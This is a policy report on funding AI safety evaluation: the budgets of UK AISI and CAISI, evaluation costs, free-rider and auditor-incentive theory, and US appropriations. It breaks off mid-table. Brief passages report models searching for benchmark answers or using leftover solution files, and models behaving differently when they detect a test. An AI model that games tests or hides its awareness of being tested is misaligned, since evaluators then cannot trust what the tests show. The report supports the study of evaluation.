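# Funding and coordinating the infrastructure for AI safety evaluation

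## What safety evaluation infrastructure is and who pays for it

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers run these tests on their own models, and third-party evaluators run them too. Third-party evaluators are organisations that neither built the model nor belong to the company that did, and some are government institutes. The tests matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because nobody yet knows what they can do. Testing requires test suites, software, computing power, secure facilities, specialist staff and the developer's agreement to give outsiders access. Evaluation infrastructure is all of these, kept ready to test the next model. People who work on the subject disagree about whether funding arrives in time, who should decide how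 it is spent, and whether governments will pay at all before something goes badly wrong.

Two government institutes come up often. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Usually shortened to UK AISI, it sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports having more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart was also founded in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a turn towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology. In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence"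 instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses CAISI, still the most common name, for all three periods.

### One evaluation from start to finish

When the American developer Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model could take over a company's computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results. Most of the work behind a test like this happens long before the evaluator receives a model.

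A safety evaluation starts with someone stating the threat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure before they run anything. "Can AI hack?" is too vague. UK AISI asked roughly whether a model could take full control of a poorly defended network on its own, once an attacker who already had access pointed the model at it.

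Choosing which threats to test takes experts and records of past attacks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), researchers chose thirteen damaging historical attacks and asked ten offensive-security specialists at Google how many days of work and how much money each would take to repeat without AI. The answers show where an attack takes the most work and money, and so where a capable model would make the most difference. Estimating the risk from a threat takes more expert time and more data. The baseline figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) come from historical attack rates and case studies, and a specialist reviewed every risk model in full.

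The tasks come next. UK AISI had long used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text, but each of these tests one skill in isolation. So it built a cyber range, a simulated network, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. Building tasks takes security engineers' time and may well be the hardest part of an evaluation, but the published guidance mostly leaves it out. The International Network's guide excludes building new tests, and NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* starts from choosing among existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

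Evaluators want a human baseline because a score of 22 steps out of 32 means little without knowing how far a person would get. UK AISI estimates that its range would take a person 20 hours. Timing real people is slow. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit evaluator, recruited professionals, recorded their screens to prevent cheating, paid bonuses for success and speed, and kept 286 usable results from about 460 attempts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had professionals attack an organisation's live network for up to 10 hours each, whereas most commercial tests last one to two weeks. Even so, logistics kept the sample too small for firm statistics. Public hacking contests are a cheaper source of baselines. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used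 an AI track at a contest that had drawn 8,129 human teams, and found that AI could solve challenges that took a median contestant about an hour. Longer tasks need much more time from each person. Ten human attempts at UK AISI's range would take around 200 hours of specialist time, and some of them would fail.

The evaluator also needs access to the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, notes that Anthropic gave the institute two successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview. CAISI relies on written agreements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about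 a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. The agreements also provide for classified testing, which presumably requires secure rooms and staff with clearances. Access therefore requires legal work and secure facilities. It also depends on developers' goodwill, because no law obliges them to listen to CAISI. This weakness is central to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy.

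The computing cost of an evaluation comes from running the test. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or up to a billion tokens for one model on one test. The model took over the whole network in three of them and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a smaller budget would have produced a lower, more reassuring score. This seems to be a general problem. McFadyen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that small token budgets can understate ability by more as models advance. They recommend that evaluators report performance as a curve over the amount of computing used.

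Models search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the environment, so evaluators also have to block access to these. The International Network recommends using a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with internet access off unless the task needs it. It also suggests small trial runs before the full evaluation, since a bug can waste the whole computing budget.

Grading a range like this one takes little work because software counts the milestones. Written answers are harder to grade, and evaluators often have a second model mark them, so staff must check a sample of its marks by hand. People also need to read the transcripts, because a run may fail from a formatting error or a refusal. Evaluators then have to state in the report which conditions the result covers. UK AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute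 concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Evaluators also need permission to publish, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Building costs and running costs

An evaluator pays once for the threat study, the range, the human baseline, the testing software and the secure room, which are in place before the first model arrives and remain afterwards. It pays with every test for tokens, transcript reading, adjustments to suit each new model and talks with the model's developer. Software is the easiest part to share, since UK AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and other bodies can use it instead of building their own.

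One-off and running costs are hard to separate because tests become obsolete. In April Mythos Preview failed UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. A newer checkpoint of the same model then solved it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and by June McFadyen and colleagues described both ranges as solved from end to end. A test that the best models pass no longer distinguishes between them, so UK AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences. Building ranges is therefore a recurring cost over several years, even though it looks like a one-off cost in any single year. A budget that covers construction only once will leave the evaluator with an obsolete test.

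Keeping test questions private makes safety evaluation more expensive. Evaluators have good reason to do so, because models trained on a benchmark's questions score higher than they should. But other evaluators cannot reuse a private test without an agreement to share it, so they may pay to build a similar one.

### Security testing and wider safety testing

The network test is a form of security testing, which examines what people could do with a model, such as carrying out cyberattacks, getting help with weapons or bypassing safeguards. In UK AISI's runs, somebody told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Propensity evaluations test whether a model would do such a thing unasked. They might reuse the same range with different instructions. However, a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, which matters more for propensity evaluations than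 for tests of ability. The model's output may not show that it has detected the test.

UK AISI lists cyber misuse and safeguards among its research areas, along with whether systems behave as intended and whether they could evade attempts to control them. CAISI's May 2026 agreements emphasise national security. Funds for "AI security" may not pay for any test of a model's own conduct, which matters when adding up spending on safety evaluation.

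### The payers

Legislatures fund the government institutes from taxes, in widely differing amounts. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Philanthropies make grants to non-profit evaluators and academic researchers. AI developers pay for tests of their own models and cover part of the cost of outside tests when they supply access and engineers' time. Clients who buy audits are a newer source of funding. This source may grow, since leading developers agreed with the White House in September 2026 to work with "independent auditors" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

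In US federal budgeting, an appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a stated period. An authorisation creates a programme or sets a spending level for it, but provides no money. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at last year's level, until a full appropriation passes.

*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a bill to authorise funds for CAISI, which the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. As of early December 2026, Congress has yet to pass a full-year budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October.

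### Three claims about the money

Critics of the present arrangements claim that money for testing arrives late, that nobody sets priorities, and that only a crisis prompts funding. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Lateness here means a long funding lag, which is the time between a need becoming known and money being available for it. The case for the claim is that budgets change more slowly than AI capabilities. Congress budgets by the year, while UK AISI's second range went from unsolved to solved in about two months. But governments have quicker routes. CAISI's money for 2026 includes part of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund outside its own appropriation. Early money can also buy the wrong thing. Two years before the Mythos test, the best models could barely finish beginner-level cyber tasks, and a range built to challenge them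 would be worthless today. This objection applies much less to staff, software and secure rooms than to test suites, because they keep their value when the tests change.

The complaint about priorities is that no organisation has the recognised authority to decide which tests come first and to direct money to them. In the United States, for example, the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Defense Department's testing as ad hoc and short of standard safety benchmarks, and proposes a coordinated hub. A White House official also cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story from October 2026.

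The best argument for having several testers is that, with different priorities, they catch more than one would. Transformer notes that UK AISI routinely finds weaknesses other agencies overlook, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several of UK AISI's findings and none of CAISI's. But UK AISI has far more money and staff, so its resources could equally explain the difference.

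The claim about crises is that governments will spend on testing only after a disaster or shock makes it politically possible. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that legislation tends to come in short bursts: capabilities increase, "then some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked". Alarm over Mythos revived interest in CAISI, which fits this pattern. Yet Britain and the United States both founded their institutes in 2023 without an AI disaster, which counts against the strict form of the claim. A weaker version is that governments will found a small institute out of foresight but won't pay for a large one until something has gone wrong. This version is harder to refute, and it leaves open the worse possibility that governments may not fund a large institute even after a shock.

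## What economic theory predicts about paying for AI testing

Economists and political scientists had explanations for all three complaints long before anyone tested an AI model. Each leads to predictions that can be checked against budgets and test reports.

### Who pays for a test that everyone can use

A public good, in the strict sense, is available to everybody once it exists, and supplying one more person costs nothing. National defence is the usual example. The economist James Buchanan called this definition highly restrictive in his chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (hosted by Econlib). He wrote in a 1965 paper that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness" (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities*, 2023). The 1965 paper was about what economists now call club goods. Many people can share a club good, but its owners can exclude anyone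 who doesn't pay, as a swimming club does.

Evaluation infrastructure includes several kinds of economic goods. Published findings and free testing software such as Inspect are close to public goods. A private test suite is a club good, because its owner decides who may use it. A specialist's time is an ordinary private good, because an hour spent on one model's transcripts can't be spent on another's. Test questions fit these categories less neatly, because each new user makes them more likely to leak into training data and so slightly less useful.

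Suppose a test suite costs $10 million to build. It is worth $3 million to each of five developers and $20 million to the public, which would suffer most of the harm from an undetected fault. Its total value is $35 million, three and a half times its cost. Yet no developer builds it alone, because that would mean spending $10 million to gain $3 million. In general, somebody will build a shared good alone only if their own benefit exceeds the full cost. Here, a developer would need more than 10/35 of the total benefit, or about 29%, but each gets only 3/35, or about 9%.

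The five developers could split the cost at $2 million each, and each would come out $1 million ahead. If only four paid, at $2.5 million each, they would still gain $500,000 apiece, while the fifth could use the suite free and keep the full $3 million benefit. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold out. But if two hold out, the other three would have to pay $10 million for $9 million of benefit, so the suite would go unfunded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats such situations as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by holding back, but all end up worse off when everyone does. This case is a little milder, because a developer that sees exactly three others willing to pay does better by joining them. Small groups therefore sometimes manage to build shared goods where large ones fail.

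Excluding non-payers removes the temptation to let others pay, but a club of developers would count only the $15 million benefit to its members. If the test suite cost $20 million, the club would not build it, even though it would be worth building for society as a whole.

A government that counted the whole $20 million public benefit would pay for the original suite by itself, and the developers would use it for free. Whoever gains most from a shared good tends to pay more than its share. But if ten countries split the public benefit evenly, each government would gain only $2 million, less than a developer does, and the governments would face the same free-rider problem as the developers.

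This theory predicts that developers will pay for tests of their own models but contribute little to test suites that their rivals can use. Governments, philanthropies or closed clubs would fund the shared suites, and the largest economies would pay the most among governments. Current funding is evidence against that last prediction, because Britain gives UK AISI far more money than the United States gives CAISI, even though the US economy is much larger.

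All of this depends on the $3 million figure, and developers may have stronger commercial reasons to test than it allows for. A developer that would lose $11 million of business without the suite would build it alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, that competition, reputation and legal pressure lead most leading developers to do some safety testing. But they describe participation as uneven. They say OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI are more variable, although xAI has since signed an agreement with CAISI. Developers also have more commercial reason to look for faults that customers would notice than for ways their models could help somebody harm strangers. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, points out that a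 developer testing its own model has a commercial incentive to release it.

Public money can also displace private money. If the five developers were about to form their club, a $10 million government grant would save them $10 million and produce no extra tests. If the club was never going to form, the same grant would buy a suite worth $35 million. Distinguishing these cases requires checking whether developers spent less on shared tests after the public money arrived, because budget totals would not show the difference. A government can reduce the risk of displacement by matching what developers contribute, so that it pays only when they do.

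### When the tested firm pays the tester

The standard case of this conflict is credit rating. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay them, and investors rely on that judgement. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models how an agency can understate risk to win business, and how a company can ask several agencies and buy only the most favourable rating. In the model, ratings are more inflated when more investors take them at face value, and when the agency expects inflated ratings to do less damage to its reputation. Both conditions seem likely in a boom. The first may also hold for AI evaluation, since few customers can judge an evaluation report for themselves.

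Bolton and colleagues found that, in this model, two competing agencies serve investors less well than one because the company can shop between them. Their remedy is to make the company pay before it hears the rating and to publish every rating, so that it has much less to gain from shopping.

Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within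 the legal limit. Auditors were 80% less likely to do so under the new system, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

Low fees help to explain the false readings. According to a longer report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a thorough audit cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The pooled fee was 45,000 rupees. In a separate arm of the trial, the state roughly doubled its own inspections, from two a year to four, and a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.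 Duflo and colleagues think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. More money for AI testing could likewise have little effect if nothing happens to a developer whose model fails.

The study made all its changes at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the pooled fee. Repeat checks would also be harder for AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure smoke from a chimney again, but a second evaluator of an AI model needs the same access as the first, and there may be no agreed true value to compare the results with.

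A compulsory fee would also deal with the free-rider problem. In the invented example, a levy of $2 million on each of the five developers would pay for the suite, and none of them could opt out. An independent body could then choose the tester. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives that include industry levies, pools run by regulators, and payment by insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. They don't recommend any of these yet, because they found little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

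Credit rating also shows how hard the remedy is to adopt. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis of 2007–08, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study ways of assigning rating agencies so that issuers of complex securities could not choose their own. According to a later SEC release, the regulator then had to set up such a system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. In January 2012, Congress's audit office counted seven alternative ways of paying rating agencies (GAO 2012). None was in use, and some of their designers saw little reason to keep working on them. That December, the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) weighed three courses of action and recommended a roundtable, according to Orrick, a law firm. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013, nearly three years after the Act.

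Even if a pooled fee paid for testing, an evaluator would still need access to a developer's next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead it to soften its conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third-party evaluators for their freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers, but notes that they need the developer's permission. Government institutes that test by voluntary agreement are in the same position.

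If payment biases results, testers whom developers choose and pay should report fewer serious weaknesses than other testers. A fair comparison needs both groups to test the same model with the same access and computing budget, because testers with less access or computing power will find fewer weaknesses regardless of who pays them. Developers would probably also publish unfavourable reports less often than favourable ones, which is difficult for outsiders to check.

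### One body choosing the tests, or several

Nobody knows in advance which method of testing for a danger is valid, meaning that it measures that danger. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of backing a valid method. A single funder then has a 40% chance of backing an invalid one. If two funders choose independently, the chance that both fail drops to 16% (0.4 × 0.4), at twice the cost.

Whether a second funder is worthwhile depends on how much a valid test is worth. The second funder raises the chance of getting one by 24 percentage points. If a valid test is worth $35 million and each attempt costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, the second attempt adds only $8.4 million in expected value, which is less than it costs. It becomes worthwhile once a valid test is worth more than about $42 million. Accepting a lot of apparent waste therefore makes sense for people who think a missed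 danger could cost billions, but not for people who expect modest harm.

The 16% figure also holds only if the two funders' mistakes are unrelated. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Funders who take advice from the same few hundred people will often back the same wrong method. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 28% of the time, and the second funder adds half as much to the chance of success as before. A single body with $20 million could also back two methods. The case for several funders is therefore a case for involving people who disagree with one another. A central body could hire some people who disagree, although it might not listen to them.

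However, funders who don't coordinate may duplicate some tests and leave other threats untested. If three funders each pick one of three threats at random, without consulting each other, all three threats get tested in only 6 of the 27 possible outcomes, or 22% of the time. On average, nearly one threat in three goes untested. A central body could assign a different threat to each funder and cover all three for the same money.

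Real funders don't choose at random, and evaluators already divide some of the work among themselves. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, while governments often specialise according to national priorities. Even so, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture, and described little outside investment in checking whether safeguards can withstand a clearly defined threat. Specialists work where they have expertise, so a gap between specialities can last a long time.

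A shared public list of who is testing what would prevent much of the accidental duplication without giving anyone control of the money. But it would not make anyone pay for the unpopular tests. Funding those requires someone with their own money or with authority over how others spend theirs.

In the credit-rating model, having several testers helps only when someone other than the developer chooses the testers and publishes all their results. If the developer chooses, each additional tester gives it another chance to shop for a favorable result.

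So if no body sets priorities, an inventory of existing tests should show near-identical tests for popular threats and none for some others. A priority-setting body should make coverage more even, but a single bad choice or budget cut could then halt a whole line of testing.

### Why governments might wait for a shock

Persuading a government to pay for testing is itself a shared good. The hypothetical test suite's $20 million public benefit, divided among 330 million people, comes to about six cents each. Nobody campaigns for that amount, since almost all of the benefit would go to other people. The cost also falls in this year's budget, while the harm that testing prevents may never become visible.

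Political scientists, notably John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland, have studied how sudden events change this. A focusing event is a rare and highly visible shock that draws attention to a problem and opens a window, a short period in which new policies become possible. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reviews three past crises and describes how such a window works. The shock concentrates the harm and makes it visible, which changes what politicians stand to gain or lose by acting. A few officials temporarily hold more authority and can get past opponents who would normally block them. The window closes when attention moves to other issues.

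According to Chatham House, crises tend to speed up the work of existing institutions and rarely create new ones. Governments responded to the financial crisis, for example, through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. Chatham House contrasts this with COVID-19, which killed millions of people and affected every country but left few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. It attributes this to weak institutions, contested expertise and disputes over blame.

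*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* by Allison and Herzog (2025) describes a similar pattern in tools for detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes. These tools improved in bursts, each after a crisis, while commercial demand steadily improved technologies that could help someone build a bomb. The parallel with AI testing is close because commercial demand also pays for more capable models. But the paper's examples are all cases where detection improved, so they leave out the crises that led to no improvement. The histories later in this report include programmes that governments built before any disaster.

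If this theory is right, testing budgets should stay roughly flat between shocks and jump soon after one, with most of the new money going to existing bodies. It would be evidence against the theory if budgets rose steadily without a shock or failed to rise after a serious one. Researchers have to decide which events count as shocks before looking at the budgets, because otherwise they could find some alarming event before any increase.

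Other things might have some of the same effects as a shock. A programme that expires on a fixed date forces legislators to decide whether to renew it, and a treaty can oblige governments to pay and give them a place to negotiate. A large buyer can directly increase a developer's incentive to pay for testing. If a defence ministry refused to buy models that had not passed the hypothetical suite, and the contract was worth $8 million in profit, the suite's value to a developer would rise from $3 million to $11 million, enough for the developer to build it alone. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into government purchasing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists procurement among the uses of third-party testing.

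These substitutes increase demand for testing faster than they increase the supply of testers. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues note that this applies only as far as signatories can find qualified assessors. A developer that finds none meets the requirement without being tested, so the requirement leads to testing only if someone has already paid to train assessors and build the tests they would use.

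## What United States budget records show about AI testing

CAISI's appropriation has stayed at about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The theory of focusing events predicts flat budgets like this between shocks. Slow procedure could also produce them, as could a Congress that reviewed the funding each year and saw no reason to increase it. Dated documents from almost every stage of the budget process help to distinguish these explanations.

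### How a dollar gets from a plan to a test

The US fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Agencies normally send their proposals to the White House's Office of Management and Budget about a year before the fiscal year starts. For fiscal 2027, NIST officials therefore had to estimate around September 2025 what CAISI would be testing up to two years later.

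The budget office revises the proposals, and the president sends Congress a request. Each agency adds a detailed justification. NIST published its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* in April 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, says the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The request therefore did not reflect the model that revived interest in the centre.

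The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each write a bill. Each bill sets totals for large accounts, and an accompanying report divides them into smaller sums and adds instructions. CAISI's money comes from NIST's main research account, called Scientific and Technical Research and Services, so it is easy to miss in the bill itself.

The House committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee had hoped to start on its bills in June, according to *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the bill that funds NIST, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science*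 (2026), still has "June" on its first page but is stamped 12 November, six months after the House committee's vote. In mid-November the Senate committee's chair had not announced whether it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

Both chambers must then pass the same text, which can be quick once the negotiators agree. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* records that the negotiators published the joint text for fiscal 2026 on 5 January 2026, the House passed it on 8 January by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it on 15 January by 82 to 15. President Trump signed it on 23 January, 18 days after it was published, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). But the two committees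 had issued their own reports in July and September 2025, and a record-long government shutdown followed, so the fiscal year was nearly four months old when the money arrived.

The 2026 act gave agencies 45 days, until 9 March, to send Congress a spending plan. NIST then has to obligate the money, which means legally committing to pay it, usually by hiring someone or signing a contract. Hiring adds a further delay. NIST's 2027 request would create 34 positions but fund only 25 full-time years of work, because NIST assumes the posts will be empty for about a quarter of the first year.

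### Why $10 million is a ceiling and $55 million is a floor

In the joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, negotiators set out how agencies should use the money. It includes "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science at NIST and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is part of the $55 million, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

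"No less than" requires NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI. Read on its own, "up to" would let NIST spend anything from nothing to $10 million of that total on expanding CAISI. Statements that Congress "gave" CAISI $10 million therefore describe the maximum the instruction allows.

The same deal gives CAISI some protection by stopping agencies from cutting any programme listed in the statement without the committees' approval, although it isn't obvious how that rule applies to a sum with no minimum. NIST seems to have used the full amount, because its 2027 submission gives CAISI's existing base as $11 million. NIST's inflation adjustment of about 1.7% for its AI work would account for less than $0.2 million of the difference.

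NIST does not always obligate all of its AI funding in the year it receives it. In fiscal 2025 it had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, leaving a quarter for later. It planned to obligate $70.0 million in 2026, although Congress had provided only $56.0 million in new funds. It also had 81 AI positions in 2025 but only 67 full-time years of work. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the shortfall may have been outside CAISI. They show some of the delay came after Congress had acted, and an earlier appropriation would not necessarily lead to more model testing if the agency struggles to hire.

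### CAISI's budget from 2024 to 2027

The table sets CAISI's figures beside the totals for NIST. A dash marks a missing figure and does not mean zero.

| Fiscal year | Body | Requested | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CAISI | — | — | — | up to $10m |
| 2025 | CAISI | — | — | — | about $10m, under a full-year stopgap, plus part of a $10m loan |
| 2025 | NIST | — | — | — | $1,157m |
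| 2026 | CAISI | — | — | — | up to $10m, plus the rest of the loan |
| 2026 | NIST | about $832m | $1,280m | — | $1,847m |
| 2027 | CAISI | $27m | — | — | none by early December 2026 |
| 2027 | NIST | $854m | about $1,000m | $1,100m | none by early December 2026 |

The enacted totals for NIST come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing. The jump in 2026 is misleading because $663 million of the total paid for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. Without them, NIST's budget rose by about 2%. According to MeriTalk, the administration had wanted to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, so Congress overruled the president on NIST as a whole but left CAISI's funding unchanged.

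The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, and its stated purposes included building evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million a year. NIST's accounts for 2025 show a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernisation from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and this may have been the first instalment. The loan has to be repaid, and a withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363, the bill to authorise CAISI, would have covered "reimbursement of loans", according to the House Science Committee.

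For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, $16 million more than the $11 million base. This was the only increase in NIST's submission, and the administration wanted to cut the agency's total by more than half. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, covering their performance, weaknesses and national security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of the increase would therefore fund work that is not safety evaluation, because measuring how well a model performs or whether it reflects particular values does little to show whether it is dangerous.

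According to its breakdown of the increase, NIST would spend $5.1 million, a little under a third, on pay and benefits for the 34 new positions. These include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work, on salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. Another $3.0 million would go to research contracts, $2.1 million to other services bought outside government and $1.8 million to equipment. With the increase, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029. That comes to $4 million for each extra report in the first year. This figure is crude because a classified test might never lead to a published report. It also looks too low now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

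The table doesn't show how either committee responded to the $27 million. The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research account, excluding local projects, which is $4 million less than the administration requested, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That leaves room for the increase but doesn't show that the committee agreed to it. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives a total for NIST but no figure for CAISI. Any separate sums would be in House Report 119-652 of May 2026 and the Senate committee's explanatory statement of November. Without the CAISI lines from those two documents, the dashes in the table don't show that either committee refused the increase.

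Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations, including IFP, wrote to the House committee's leaders on 21 April, three weeks before the vote. They asked for increases to both the $55 million and the $10 million.

### The stopgap law

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began. A continuing resolution signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December 2026, largely at 2026 levels. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports these terms for military construction, citing the Congressional Research Service, and the same expiry date applies across the government.

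The stopgap law covers 72 days, from 1 October to 11 December. If NIST spends CAISI's money evenly over the year, CAISI's $11 million base provides about $2.2 million for that period. If Congress had granted the full $27 million request on time, CAISI would have had about $5.3 million, around $3 million more.

CAISI may have less to spend than it did in 2026. Its Technology Modernization Fund loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless some of that money is left over or another source has replaced it, the centre's annual funding has fallen by roughly a quarter, from about $15 million to about $11 million. The cut would have come in the same autumn that leading developers agreed to outside audits.

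Continuing resolutions normally forbid "new starts", meaning projects or activities that the previous year's appropriation did not fund. If this one follows the usual pattern, CAISI can keep testing models, probably including new ones, because it tested models last year. A separate programme that Congress had never funded would have to wait. The amount of money is likely to limit CAISI more than this rule does, since last year's rate of spending cannot pay for 34 more people.

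Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap spending bill. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White House has already sent a list of the anomalies it wants in the next stopgap, and mentions munitions, a battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence system. An anomaly for CAISI would be the quickest way for Congress to fund the 2027 increase without finishing the full-year bill. It would cost very little compared with those defence items, but someone would still have to request it.

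### Setting the delay against the speed of AI progress

By 11 December 2026, the funding lag will have reached 15 months if the need became known in September 2025, when agencies normally submit their proposals, or 8 months if it became known in April 2026, when NIST published its request. Both figures are minimums, because even if Congress passed a full budget on 11 December, NIST would have until 25 January 2027 to submit its spending plan, and the new staff would arrive after that.

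METR tracks progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) used a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time, and found that this length doubles about every four months. If that rate holds, task length grows by a factor of about 13 (2^3.75) in 15 months. A model that could manage one-hour tasks when NIST drafted its request would be followed by one that could manage thirteen-hour tasks by the time the stopgap ran out.

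| Start of the count | Months to 11 December 2026 | Growth if length doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6.5 months |
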